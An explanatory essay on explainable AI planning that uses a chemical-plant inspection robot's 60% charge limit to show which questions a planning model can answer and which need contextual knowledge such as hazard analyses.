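# Explaining AI planning decisions that need knowledge beyond the planning model

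## Planning models, plans and contextual knowledge

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Aiello and Georgievski's *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) traces it to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some independence. Planners have since been used in work where a mistake can injure people, such as oil-well drilling (*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, 2019).

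A planner searches a formal description of a task, called the planning model, and returns a plan, which sets out the actions it proposes for reaching the goals, with their order and times. Because the planner uses only this model, an engineer can often show exactly how the plan follows from it. But the planner has no information about why the model contains a particular limit or rule, or why anyone should trust the facts in it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that the model itself is also often opaque to users.

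### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a robot in a chemical plant has to inspect tank A and then tank B. Its battery is at 70%, and it reaches the only charger on its way from A to B.

| Action | Charge (percentage points) | Time | Needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect tank A | uses 20 | 10 minutes | the 20 points it uses |
| Recharge | rises past 60% | 30 minutes | robot at the charger |
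| Inspect tank B | uses 25 | 15 minutes | tank A done, charge at least 60% |

A planning model for this job lists the objects (robot, tanks, charger) and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The model also holds the initial state, including the 70% charge, and the goals, which are to have both tanks inspected. Constraints, such as the rule that A comes before B, limit how the planner may reach the goals. The metric is the quantity to optimise, which here means minimising total time.

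The standard language for writing all this down is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, describe the version that settled how to write numbers and added durations and metrics. A PDDL model has two parts. The domain description holds the general kinds of action, and the problem description holds the particular objects, initial state, goals and metric, so that one domain can serve many problems. In the robot's domain, inspecting tank B would look roughly like this:

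```
(:durative-action inspect-tank-b
 :parameters (?r - robot)
 :duration (= ?duration 15)
 :condition (and (at start (inspected tank-a))
                 (at start (>= (charge ?r) 60)))
 :effect (and (at start (decrease (charge ?r) 25))
              (at end (inspected tank-b))))
```

The action lasts 15 minutes. When it starts, the robot must already have inspected tank A and have at least 60% charge. A full model would also track the robot's position, which this fragment leaves out. The model deducts the 25 points of charge at the start, although a real battery drains gradually. Fox and Long recommend this conservative approach because it stops a planner from committing the same energy to two overlapping activities.

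Their paper has a similar action for a planetary rover, but there the energy threshold is a formula. The rover may set off only if its energy is at least the travel time multiplied by its rate of energy use, so a reader can see that the threshold ensures the rover has enough energy to arrive. The inspection robot's threshold is just the number 60, for a trip that uses 25, and nothing in the file explains the other 35.

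### What search and validation establish

The simplest search starts from the initial state, picks an action whose preconditions hold, works out the resulting state, and repeats until the goals hold. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another action. In the robot example, the robot can't inspect tank B first because tank A comes before it. After tank A, the charge is 50%, but B requires 60%. The planner therefore produces a plan to inspect A, recharge and inspect B, which takes 55 minutes. Realistic problems are far larger. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the single action of loading a container onto a truck has 45 million possible instances.

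What a finished search establishes depends on the planner. Many planners stop once they find a plan that works, but an optimal planner is also supposed to find the cheapest one. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) point out that its users have to trust that the plan is correct, that no cheaper plan exists, and that a task reported as unsolvable really has no solution. In their approach, the planner outputs a proof of optimality that a separate program can check. The proof describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and a cost of reaching it. It shows that the set contains the initial state at cost zero, that no action leads out of the set, and that no goal state in the set is cheaper than the plan. Every reachable pair is therefore in the set, so no cheaper plan exists. For the robot, with minutes as the cost, such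 a proof would rule out any plan that takes less than 55 minutes.

Plan validation is a more modest check, in which a program called a validator steps through a candidate plan and checks whether each precondition holds when the planning model requires it and whether the goals hold at the end. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) explain that this adds trust because a validator should be much simpler than a planner, and so easier to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes. They think the usual validator, VAL, has lost some of that advantage because timed actions complicate the rules and VAL is written in C++. Their own validator comes with a machine-checked proof that it follows the rules they set out.

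A validator can give specific reasons why a plan fails. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) applied the validator VAL to plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander that had failed in 2003. VAL showed that one plan, which included a long series of microscope images of a rock, never moved the microscope to the rock or focused it. Given a plan for the inspection robot that skipped the recharge, VAL would similarly report that the charge is 50 where the model requires 60.

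All of this is relative to the model. In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) distinguish between verifying a plan, verifying the planning algorithm, and verifying that the model captures what experts know about the world. They warn that checking only one of these leaves room for errors. For example, if someone mistypes 60 as 40, the planner drops the recharge and returns a 25-minute plan, which passes validation and could also be proved optimal.

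Engineers can test the model too. In *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, Shrinah and Eder (2018) use model checkers, programs that explore the states a system can reach, to look for violations of a safety property. They discard violations that no sound planner could encounter while pursuing a goal. The test is useful, but somebody has to state the property first, so the knowledge still has to come from outside the model. For the robot, that property would be some version of the reserve behind the 60%.

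### Why recharge, and why 60%?

An operator who sees the robot stop at the charger might ask, "Why recharge?" The model contains the answer. The charge is 50% after tank A, and inspecting tank B requires 60%, so the robot recharges first. A fuller answer would also include the order of the tanks. If the robot could visit B first, it would leave with 70%, return with 45%, and finish tank A with 25% left, in 25 minutes and without recharging. Methods for computing such answers from the model are well developed.

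The question "Why 60%?" cannot be answered from the model or any log of the search. The planner used the number, but the reason for it is in the plant's hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong and what protects against it. The analysts reached 60 by allowing 25 points for the round trip to tank B, 20 for a long escape route because the west exit is closed, and 15 for error in the charge sensor.

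Knowledge of this sort is contextual knowledge, which bears on a planning decision but is in neither the planning model nor the record of the search. Much of it consists of rationales, the reasons why each element of the model is there and has the value it does. Some of it is about the facts that people or instruments supply, for example which gauge produced the 70% reading and when it was last calibrated.

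*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a request for an explanation as an attempt to get knowledge that the questioner lacks and believes the system must have. With "Why 60%?", that belief is mistaken because the system never had the knowledge.

The model builder could put some of this knowledge into the model. The precondition could be written as a sum of three named quantities, trip energy, escape reserve and sensor margin, so that anyone who opened the file could see the arithmetic. But the file still wouldn't explain why the escape reserve is 20, which involves a closed exit and somebody's judgement about which emergencies to provide for. Each addition would bring more knowledge into the model but still leave some outside it. Planning also has a tradition of keeping models lean. McDermott's maxim for PDDL was "physics, not advice", which Fox and Long take to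 mean that a model should describe the world and leave out hints about how to search. They admit that no model is purely physics. The 60% precondition is an example, because the robot is physically able to drive to tank B on 50%, and the precondition presents a safety decision as a physical limit.

The breakdown matters most when something changes. If the west exit reopens, the robot may spend half an hour at the charger for a reason that no longer applies, until someone reviews the 20 points. If a heavier camera makes the trip use 30 points of charge instead of 25, an engineer would correct the action's effect but could easily leave the precondition at 60. That would cut the safety reserve by five points without anyone having decided to do so.

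### Who asks, and what a missing answer costs

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, divide the people who want explanations into end users, domain designers (who build the model) and algorithm designers (who build the planner). *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) calls this division broad and says finer ones are possible. Safety-critical work needs a finer one, because this one omits the approver, who must decide whether the system may run, and the investigator, who arrives after something has gone wrong. A missing explanation affects operators, model builders, approvers and investigators differently. The clearest evidence comes from two accidents that involved no automated planner, but in which people had to work with limits and settings without being able to see the reasons for them.

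For an operator, a wrong explanation can be worse than none. Suppose someone tells the operator that the 60% limit is meant to spare the battery. Late in a shift, the recharge then seems optional, so the operator overrides the limit and sends the robot to tank B with a displayed charge of 50%. If the sensor reads 15 points too high, the true charge is 35%. The trip uses 25 points, leaving 10 for an escape route that needs 20.

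The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 had a limit of this kind on the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly a measure of how much control-rod capacity is still in the reactor core. When the margin is low, most of the rods are out. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that this was dangerous because a fully withdrawn rod, when reinserted during an emergency shutdown, at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Yet the system that calculated the margin took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle, stood about 50 metres from the control console, and was meant to guide operators in the steady-state control of power distribution. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that night, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation never mentioned that a low margin turned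 the emergency protection into its opposite. Dyatlov went to prison over the accident and had a strong motive to stress this, but the IAEA report does count poor communication between designers, operators and regulators among the critical factors.

An approver who sees the 60% figure without the hazard analysis cannot tell whether it is generous or reckless, and can only approve it unchecked or refuse a system that may be sound. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996, is the standard example of unchecked approval. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had found seven variables in the guidance software that could overflow during a conversion. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that physical limits or a large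 safety margin would keep the values small. They were wrong about one variable, and its overflow led to the loss of the rocket. The board found no justification for the choice in the source code, and wrote that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore includes an instruction to identify every implicit assumption about such values in the flight code and its justification documents.

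The same flight shows why a model builder needs the reason for a number as well as the number itself. The faulty conversion belonged to an alignment routine that served no purpose after lift-off but kept running until 50 seconds after the start of flight mode. On earlier Ariane rockets, ground equipment needed those 50 seconds to regain control if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need them. The engineers kept the setting anyway, and the board presumed they did so because it seemed unwise to change software that had worked well. Model builders often inherit numbers without reasons, and leaving those numbers unchanged is a reasonable instinct.

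Language models now draft planning models from written descriptions, so planning models may soon contain numbers that nobody had a reason for choosing. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) notes that the result depends heavily on the language model's own knowledge of the world. One way to correct such drafts, used in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), is to run known good plans through the plan validator VAL and return any failure to the language model. This can expose a threshold that is too strict but not one that is too loose, because a plan in which the robot leaves for tank B on a full battery is valid whether the draft requires 60% or 30%.

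Investigators need to know the reason for a decision as it stood when the decision was made. If the robot stops working on the escape route, they have to find out whether the 60% was wrong from the start, had gone out of date, or was right but ignored, because each finding makes different people responsible. The IAEA's advisory group faced this problem in 1986. Soviet experts told it that the Chernobyl operators had broken a series of rules, and the group found the account plausible, although it had no evidence from which to judge whether the rules suited the reactor. Its revised report, published six years later after two Soviet committees had produced their own accounts, names features of the reactor's design, including the control rods, as a primary influence on the course of the accident.

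## Answering what the planning model can answer

Anyone who has to explain a plan should get what they can out of the planning model before turning to the hazard analysis. Researchers have written many programs that compute model-based explanations, which draw only on the planning model and the plan. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues divide these programs by what the person asking lacks. Some people have the same model as the planner but can't search it as thoroughly, and others have a different model in mind. Chakraborti and colleagues write that "there is no need to explain" when a person matches the planner in both respects.

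The operator who asks "Why 60%?" is a counterexample. That operator may know the rule and see at once that it forces a recharge, but not know why the rule exists. Four methods cover most of what a planning model can explain, and each can trace the recharge to the 60% rule but can't explain the reason for the rule.

### Tracing an action to the goal

The simplest answer to "Why recharge?" is to point out what the recharge makes possible. A causal link records that one action produces a fact, that a later action needs this fact as a precondition, and that nothing in between undoes it. If "charge at least 60%" counts as a fact, the robot's plan contains these links, among others:

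- Inspecting tank A produces "tank A inspected", which inspecting tank B needs.
- Recharging produces "charge at least 60%", which inspecting tank B needs.
- Inspecting tank B produces "tank B inspected", which is a goal.

In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) turned such chains into formal proofs. Under two of their rules, an action is necessary if it achieves a goal or if it supplies a precondition of another necessary action. Recharging is therefore necessary because it supplies a precondition of inspecting tank B, which achieves a goal. Further rules handle plans that a planner builds by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. In their example, a phone user's task is to send a picture. The user opens the photo album because that allows them to select a picture, which in turn allows them to send it. Their prototype found such proofs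 within a few seconds.

"Necessary" has a narrow meaning here, because the proof shows what the recharge contributes to this plan but not whether another plan could do without it. Like any proof, it needs premises, and it takes them from the problem specification, which Seegebarth and colleagues call "the most fundamental, unquestionable raison d'être for any plan". The 60% is one of those premises, so the proof doesn't justify it.

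Causal links can also mislead about matters inside the model. Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, imagine a robot that has to serve a coke and also keep a coke in the fridge, which has room for only one. The robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling needs an empty fridge, and serving empties it, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. The usual reading of this link is that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge. That explanation is wrong because it treats the empty fridge as something that only makes refilling possible, when it is the reason the robot has to refill.

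The proposed remedy is a counterfactual test. A fact that holds just before an action required that action if, had the fact been false, the robot could have skipped the action and still reached the goal using only actions from the rest of the plan. A precondition that fails this test only enabled the action. For example, the empty fridge required the refill, because the robot would not have needed to refill the fridge if there had still been a coke in it after serving.

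For the inspection robot, this test finds a connection between inspecting tank A and recharging that causal links miss. The robot can recharge at any level of charge, so no precondition connects the two actions. But if the charge had still been at least 60% after tank A, the robot could have gone straight to tank B. The better explanation is therefore that inspecting tank A leaves the charge at 50%, which requires a recharge, and that the recharge enables the inspection of tank B. A program can find causal links quickly even in long plans, but Lindner and Olz prove that their test is NP-complete, and they expect the effort to grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For a demonstration with a three-action plan, the whole computation took 120 milliseconds.

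Two of their other examples show how much an explanation depends on choices made outside the plan. In one, a robot carries a chair from an office to a hallway. The chair's being in the office enables the move if the modeller wrote the goal as "chair in the hallway", but requires it if the modeller wrote "chair out of the office". In the other, a robot serves coffee and a glass of water to someone who wanted a drink. Either would satisfy the goal of serving a drink, and the plan doesn't show which one the robot served for that purpose. Lindner and Olz leave this problem open because they think the system would need to know that people serve water alongside coffee and not the other way round. The 60% limit has a similar problem. The modeller wrote it as a precondition and nothing marks it as a safety reserve, so a program will present it as an ordinary enabling condition, like an open door.

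### Trying the alternative

Someone who asks "Why recharge?" often means "Why recharge rather than go straight to tank B?" A question of the form "why A rather than B?" is a contrastive question, and the alternative B is its foil. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer such questions by planning again with the foil imposed:

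1. The operator asks, "Why does the robot recharge, rather than not recharging?"
2. A program turns the foil into a constraint, which here is that the plan contains no recharge.
3. The program adds the constraint to the planning model to create a hypothetical model.
4. The planner searches the hypothetical model for a hypothetical plan.
5. The operator compares the two plans and can ask again, adding more constraints.

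Because step 3 produces an ordinary planning model, the plant can keep using the planner it already trusts. The work lies in compiling the constraint, which means expressing it in PDDL. To forbid an action, the program invents a fact that is true at the start and that the goal requires, and then makes the action delete it. For the recharge, the additions would look roughly like this:

```
(:init ... (not-done-recharge robot1))

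(:durative-action recharge ...
 :effect (and ...
   (at start (not (not-done-recharge ?r)))))

(:goal (and (inspected tank-a) (inspected tank-b)
            (not-done-recharge robot1)))
```

No action can make the fact true again, so any plan that includes a recharge misses the goal. To force an action into the plan, the program adds to the goal a fact that only this action can make true. Krarup and colleagues give compilations for seven kinds of question, which they took from a study of what people ask about plans. Some concern the order or timing of actions. Another kind is about why the robot did one thing at a given moment rather than something else. To answer it, the program runs the original plan up to that moment, substitutes the other action, and has the planner continue from the resulting state.

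The method works well when the reason for an action is in the planning model, because the user then needs no explanation beyond a comparison of the two plans. In the warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets to shelves, and the plan has Tom drive off to another shelf after finishing its work, which looks pointless. When the user forbids the drive, the plan grows from about 20.0 to 23.5 time units, because Tom now stands in front of the shelf that Jerry has to reach.

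The planner can also give an answer that satisfies the wording of a question but misses the point. When a user asked why Tom didn't prepare a certain extra shelf, the planner produced a plan in which Tom prepared it but nobody used it. Krarup and colleagues then required the shelf to contribute to a goal. In the new plan, which took 29.0 time units, Tom put a pallet down on that shelf and picked it up again. The planner has no information about what the user hoped to gain from the shelf.

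By definition, every plan for the hypothetical model is also a plan for the original one. This suits safety-critical work, because an operator can explore without getting a plan that breaks a rule. But it also means the operator can only make the model stricter.

Making the task stricter does not help much in the inspection robot's case. With the recharge forbidden, the robot has 50% charge after tank A but needs 60% for tank B, and it cannot visit tank B first, so the task is unsolvable. The operator learns that the recharge is unavoidable, but not which rule makes it so. Krarup and colleagues leave the explanation of unsolvable tasks to other methods.

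Asking what happens with a lower limit would be more informative. Lowering the limit relaxes the model, so the question falls outside their definition, but an engineer can edit the number and run the planner again. With the limit at 50, the robot goes directly from tank A to tank B and finishes in 25 minutes instead of 55. The plant would therefore save 30 minutes per inspection round if a better charge sensor or a shorter escape route allowed the analysts to lower the limit by ten points.

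The planning model is enough to work out that the limit adds 30 minutes to the plan, but not to judge whether the limit is worth having. Any limit from 25 to 50 gives the same 25-minute plan, and any limit above 50, up to the present 60, gives the same 55-minute plan. A limit of 25 would allow trips with no reserve at all, but this makes no difference in the model because the length of the plan doesn't depend on whether the robot could escape.

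### Finding what conflicts

An operator who has forbidden the recharge and got no plan will want to know which requirements clash. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use two definitions to answer this:

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists as soon as the user drops any one of them.
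- A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, although removing only some of them would not be enough.

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both take place in the evening, so together they form the only minimal unsolvable subset. There are two minimal correction sets, one containing only cooking and the other only the match. Shopping appears in neither, because it isn't part of the conflict. To make a task solvable, the user has to give up at least one goal from every unsolvable subset. The minimal correction sets are exactly the selections of goals that do this without including a superfluous goal.

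Goals in this framework can also describe the whole course of a plan, such as never taking the children shopping, so constraints can go into the set as well. If "never recharge" joins the robot's other requirements, the only minimal unsolvable subset has four members. The goal of inspecting tank A isn't one of them, because the order rule already forces the robot to do that before tank B. Giving up any one of the four restores a plan:

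| Requirement given up | Resulting plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect tank B | Tank A only | 10 minutes |
| Tank A before tank B | Tank B, then tank A | 25 minutes |
| At least 60% charge for tank B (lowered to 50%) | Tank A, then tank B | 25 minutes |
| Never recharge | Tank A, recharge, tank B | 55 minutes |

This is much better than a bare failure, but it could mislead an operator in a hurry because it presents the four requirements as equally important. The operator made up "never recharge" a minute ago, while the 60% limit is there so that the robot can get out in an emergency. Going by the table alone, dropping the 60% limit looks like one of the two best ways to finish both tanks.

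*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes a tool that separates hard goals, which every plan must meet, from soft goals, and works out how the soft goals depend on each other when the plan has a maximum cost. An engineer could make the 60% limit a hard goal, which would be safer because it could not then be traded against other goals. But the engineer needs to know the reason for the limit to decide that it should be hard, and the operator cannot learn that reason from the label.

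The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a realistic model may produce more of them than users want to read. Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to identify the type of question, translate it into formal goals and put the result into words, while conventional planning software works out the conflicts. The system also suggests questions, because people without planning experience struggled to think of them in a pilot study. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, the software returns the match as the goal to drop, and the language model replies that the parent would have to cancel it. In a plant, the same system could tell an operator in the same friendly tone that they would need to lower the charge limit. This would be a correct statement about the model, but the operator could easily take it as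 advice.

Other researchers explain unsolvable tasks by changing them. An excuse, one approach in the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, changes facts about the starting situation until the task has a solution. A program could similarly report that the robot would not have needed the charger if it had started with 80% charge. *Why Couldn't You do that?*, a 2019 paper on foils that leave no plan, instead uses simplified versions of the model. A version simple enough to have a plan supplies a series of subgoals, and a more detailed version shows which one can't be reached. This method suits the forbidden recharge. If the model ignores charge, the robot inspects tank A and then tank B. With charge included, it can still inspect tank A but can't start on tank B.

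Real batteries drain continuously, which makes the problem harder. A hybrid system combines continuous change like this with discrete events, such as starting an inspection. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* explains that planning for these systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. If a planner returns nothing, it may have missed a plan or there may not be one. The thesis therefore uses bounded reachability analysis, which examines the states the system can reach within a fixed limit, to prove that no plan exists within that limit.

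To locate the cause, the thesis looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that have no common solution but would have one if any single constraint went away. If *s* is the starting charge and *c* the charge when the robot leaves for tank B, the forbidden recharge gives this set:

```
s = 70
c = s - 20
c >= 60
```

This applies the idea of a minimal unsolvable subset to the arithmetic. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) presents a companion method that looks for waypoints, which are states that every successful run must pass through, and offers one that the system cannot reach as the explanation. For the robot, that waypoint is starting the trip to tank B with at least 60% charge. These newer methods locate the obstacle more precisely and in more realistic models, but they still don't give the reason for a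 number such as the 60% minimum.

### Correcting the user's model

The discussion so far assumes that the operator knows the rules in the planning model. A new operator might never have heard of the 60% rule and might think the robot needs only the 25 points the trip uses. To that operator, the obvious plan is tank A followed by tank B in 25 minutes, and the recharge seems to waste half an hour.

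*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model. It represents both the user's and the planner's models as lists of statements, such as "inspecting tank B requires 60% charge". A program starts from the user's list and tries single changes that bring it closer to the planner's list, until the planner's plan is optimal in the edited model. The smallest such set of changes is a minimally complete explanation. The 2017 definition of an explanation also accepted changes that only brought the plan closer to optimal, but the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) requires them to make it optimal.

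The new operator needs only one correction, the 60% rule, to see that the 55-minute plan is the best available. If the operator didn't know the order rule either, the program would have to give both rules. Someone who learned only the 60% rule would expect the robot to visit tank B first, on 70%, and someone who learned only the order rule would expect it to go from tank A to tank B on 50%. Either way, the operator would still see a 25-minute plan. Reconciliation is good at finding the rules that a particular person lacks and leaving out differences that don't affect the plan.

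A short explanation of a plan can stop being sufficient when the listener learns more about the planning model. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Telling a person who doesn't know this that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain why Fetch tucks it. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, and don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too, the plan will seem to be missing a step. A monotonic explanation avoids this because it remains valid whatever other differences the person discovers between their model and the robot's. In the Fetch example, it takes two corrections instead of one, but the extra sentence is probably worthwhile for operators who will keep learning about a system for years.

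The computation can be slow. In tests where the two models differed in ten places, the program often needed only one to three corrections, but to find them it had to check repeatedly whether a plan was optimal. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

Another difficulty is finding out what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the program has the user's model in PDDL, but acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn that model. Krarup and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their users reveal their expectations by asking questions.

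A more serious problem for safety is that every correction must agree with the planner's model. Without this requirement, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out, the planner could persuade people with explanations that are false according to its own model. But the requirement also treats that model as correct. In the example of the mistyped limit of 40, an experienced operator who remembers the limit as 60 would object when the robot skips the charger. Reconciliation would identify the difference between the two models and tell the operator that the trip requires only 40%. That explanation would be formally correct even though the operator had the right number.

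Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to argue back and have the planner's model changed instead. But their method gives neither side the evidence for 60, which is in the hazard analysis. If the operator and the planner agree on 60, the program finds nothing to correct and offers no explanation.

### Letting operators challenge the plan

In *A new OWLAPI interface for HEX-Programs*, Schüller argues that explainability in planning should mainly let operators challenge the system and ask for alternatives under different assumptions. The paper describes a production planner written in answer set programming, a logic language in which rules define what counts as a solution and a solver finds the solutions. In Schüller's view, the program and the language's formal semantics already fix the rationale behind the planner's decisions. Explaining a decision in the classical sense would mean teaching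 operators those semantics and showing them the program, which would be impractical and wouldn't help them.

Schüller's example is a small factory in which two robots open, close and paint boxes. The normal plan takes three steps. An operator can ask which robots the factory could switch off if it had five steps, and the solver finds that one robot can do all the work. If the factory has only two steps, the operator can ask which box to leave out. Each question takes only a few extra lines of code.

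Newer tools make this sort of exploration practical when there are very many plans. *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* (Gnad, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) presents planpilot, which works with "facets", actions that some plans use and others don't. By requiring or forbidding one facet after another, a user can narrow down a huge set of plans without reading through them. The facets available depend on how the model is set up. For the inspection robot, every plan includes the recharge when the limit is 60, but the recharge is optional when the limit is 50. Whoever set the limit therefore determined whether the operator could explore plans without a recharge.

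Schüller is right that the semantics determine what follows from the program, but they don't explain why a rule is in it. The program would apply a mistyped 40 just as it would a carefully derived 60. This hardly matters in the factory, because an operator who leaves out a box knows that the factory loses one painted box. Challenging the system works well when the person asking can judge both sides of the trade-off.

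When the operator asks for a limit of 50, the planner returns a plan that is 30 minutes shorter and looks no worse. Nothing in the plan shows that an error in the charge sensor could now leave the robot unable to escape. An operator who can't change the limit might not need to know this, but one who is allowed to waive it needs to know what it protects. That operator will have to make this decision more often as the tool gets better at finding faster alternatives.

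## Recognising questions that need outside knowledge

An operator can get an answer to "Why recharge?" from the planning model, but not to the similar-looking question "Why 60%?". A colleague or piece of software has to tell such questions apart before answering them. Otherwise the operator may get a true statement about the model and mistake it for the reason behind the rule.

### Same files, different answers

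A question needs outside knowledge if its true answer could differ between two situations in which the planning model, the plan and the record of the search are identical. A program given only these three inputs can't distinguish the two situations, so any definite answer it gives will be wrong in at least one of them, even with a better algorithm or a faster computer.

Three plants could all be using the inspection robot's model:

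- In one, the hazard analysts calculated the 60% from the trip, the escape route and sensor error.
- In another, a regulation requires 60% charge for any battery vehicle near the tanks, and nobody at the plant did any arithmetic.
- In the last, the analysts arrived at 50% and someone typed 60 by mistake.

All three files contain the line `(>= (charge ?r) 60)`, and the planner returns the same 55-minute plan from the same search. But the answer to "Why 60%?" is different in each plant, and so is what a manager can do about the half-hour recharge. If the figure is an escape reserve set by the analysts, the manager can ask them to review it. If it comes from a regulation, the manager has to go to the regulator. If it is a typing error, it can be corrected the same afternoon. "Why recharge?" has the same answer in all three plants, because the answer depends only on the model and the plan.

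The standard format has no place for the missing reason. Krarup and colleagues' formal definition includes actions, objects, goals, a metric and time windows, but not reasons. An engineer can type a comment next to the 60, but planners ignore comments, and "see hazard analysis" could appear in all three files, including the one with the typing error. Such a comment is contextual knowledge stored in the same file, and somebody still has to check it.

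A language model will readily suggest a reason for the limit, such as preserving the battery. But without documents from the plant, it has no more information than the planner about which of the three plants this is. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a language model without access to a robot's logs may make up its answers.

Whether a question needs outside knowledge often depends on whether one reads it as being about the world or about the planner. "Does the robot need to recharge?" is about the physical robot, whose real charge after tank A may not be 50%, so answering it needs outside knowledge. "Why did the planner include a recharge?" is about a choice the planner made from figures in the model, so answering it does not.

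Finding two situations with different answers proves that a question needs outside knowledge, but failing to find any may only mean that we haven't thought of the right ones. The best evidence that the model is enough is a program that computes the answer.

### Six kinds of contextual question

Applied to the robot, the test picks out at least six kinds of question. In each row below, the two plants have identical files.

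| What the question is about | Question | In one plant | In another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a constraint or number | Why 60%? | The hazard analysts calculated it | Someone mistyped 50 |
| Choice of goal or weight | Why minimise time rather than battery wear? | Inspections must finish before the shift changes | The modeller copied the metric from another project |
| Trust in an input fact | Is the starting charge really 70%? | A technician calibrated the gauge last week | Nobody has calibrated the gauge since fitting it |
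| Option missing from the model | Why not swap the battery? | Engineers rejected this because of the risk of sparks | Nobody thought of it |
| Fit with today's conditions | Do we still need 60% today? | The west exit is closed | The west exit reopened this morning |
| Authority | Who can let the robot leave with 55%? | Only the safety manager | The shift supervisor, for a single trip |

Practitioners raise the same issues. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four experts in planning routes for many robots or game characters at once. In warehouses, engineers sometimes have to change the planner's constraints on the spot, for example to keep robots out of an area during maintenance. A program could then explain a detour by pointing to the closed area, but it could not determine whether a technician was still working there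 or someone had forgotten to lift the restriction.

Developers in the same industry spend much of their time tuning cost functions, the formulas that score routes, until robots take the paths the developers expect. Brandao and colleagues built a prototype that answers questions about one kind of weight, a robot's priority. If a user asks why a robot didn't take a particular path, the program tries different priorities until it finds the lowest one at which that path would become optimal, then reports that threshold to the user. The threshold doesn't explain why the engineers gave every robot equal priority.

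Questions about the source of a fact come up even in the home. Wachowiak and colleagues asked 100 people what they would want household robots to be able to answer, and one asked, "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" A planner is given "this dish is dirty" as part of the initial state, so the answer depends on the camera and the software that classified the dish, just as trust in the robot's 70% reading depends on the gauge.

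Another participant asked, "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" If the robot's model has no action for asking its owner, a planner can't compare asking first with throwing the milk away immediately. The method that Krarup and colleagues use for contrastive questions has the same limit, because the user and the planner must share a vocabulary, including the names of actions. A program could report that the model has no such action, but it could not find out whether the designers left it out on purpose, which is probably what the owner wants to know.

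Fox and colleagues give an example of a mismatch between the model and actual conditions, in which an unexpected current slows down an underwater vehicle. Cases like this raise two of the six questions they list for explainable planning, namely why the system needs to make a new plan and why it doesn't. They describe software called ROSPlan that can help with the first. It collects the fixed facts that the plan's actions depend on, such as a connection between two waypoints, and alerts the planning system if one of them changes. This works for facts in the model, but the west exit is not in the inspection robot's model, so its reopening would trigger no alert. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview of the wider field by Baier, Keane and colleagues, includes how to account for events that the model did not capture in its list of open questions.

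One of the household questions, "Are other humans able to give you tasks?", is about authority. In a chemical plant, it is easy to confuse permission with access. The software may let a shift supervisor type in 55, but this doesn't show that the plant allows supervisors to decide how much reserve the robot carries.

### Questions that need both

A planner can answer only part of many practical questions. For example, a supervisor might ask, "Could we lower the limit to 50 tonight?" The planner can calculate that this would save 30 minutes. The trip would leave 25 points, but only the hazard analysis shows that the escape reserve and sensor margin together require 35. The supervisor also needs to know who can approve the change.

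Questions that compare the safety of plans often need outside knowledge. One question Fox and colleagues list is why a proposed plan is more efficient, safer or cheaper than the one the user had in mind. They suggest scoring both plans with the validator VAL, which can apply a different metric from the one the planner used. This works well for cost or time, but for safety someone first has to write a metric for risk, and deciding what to include takes the same knowledge that went into the hazard analysis.

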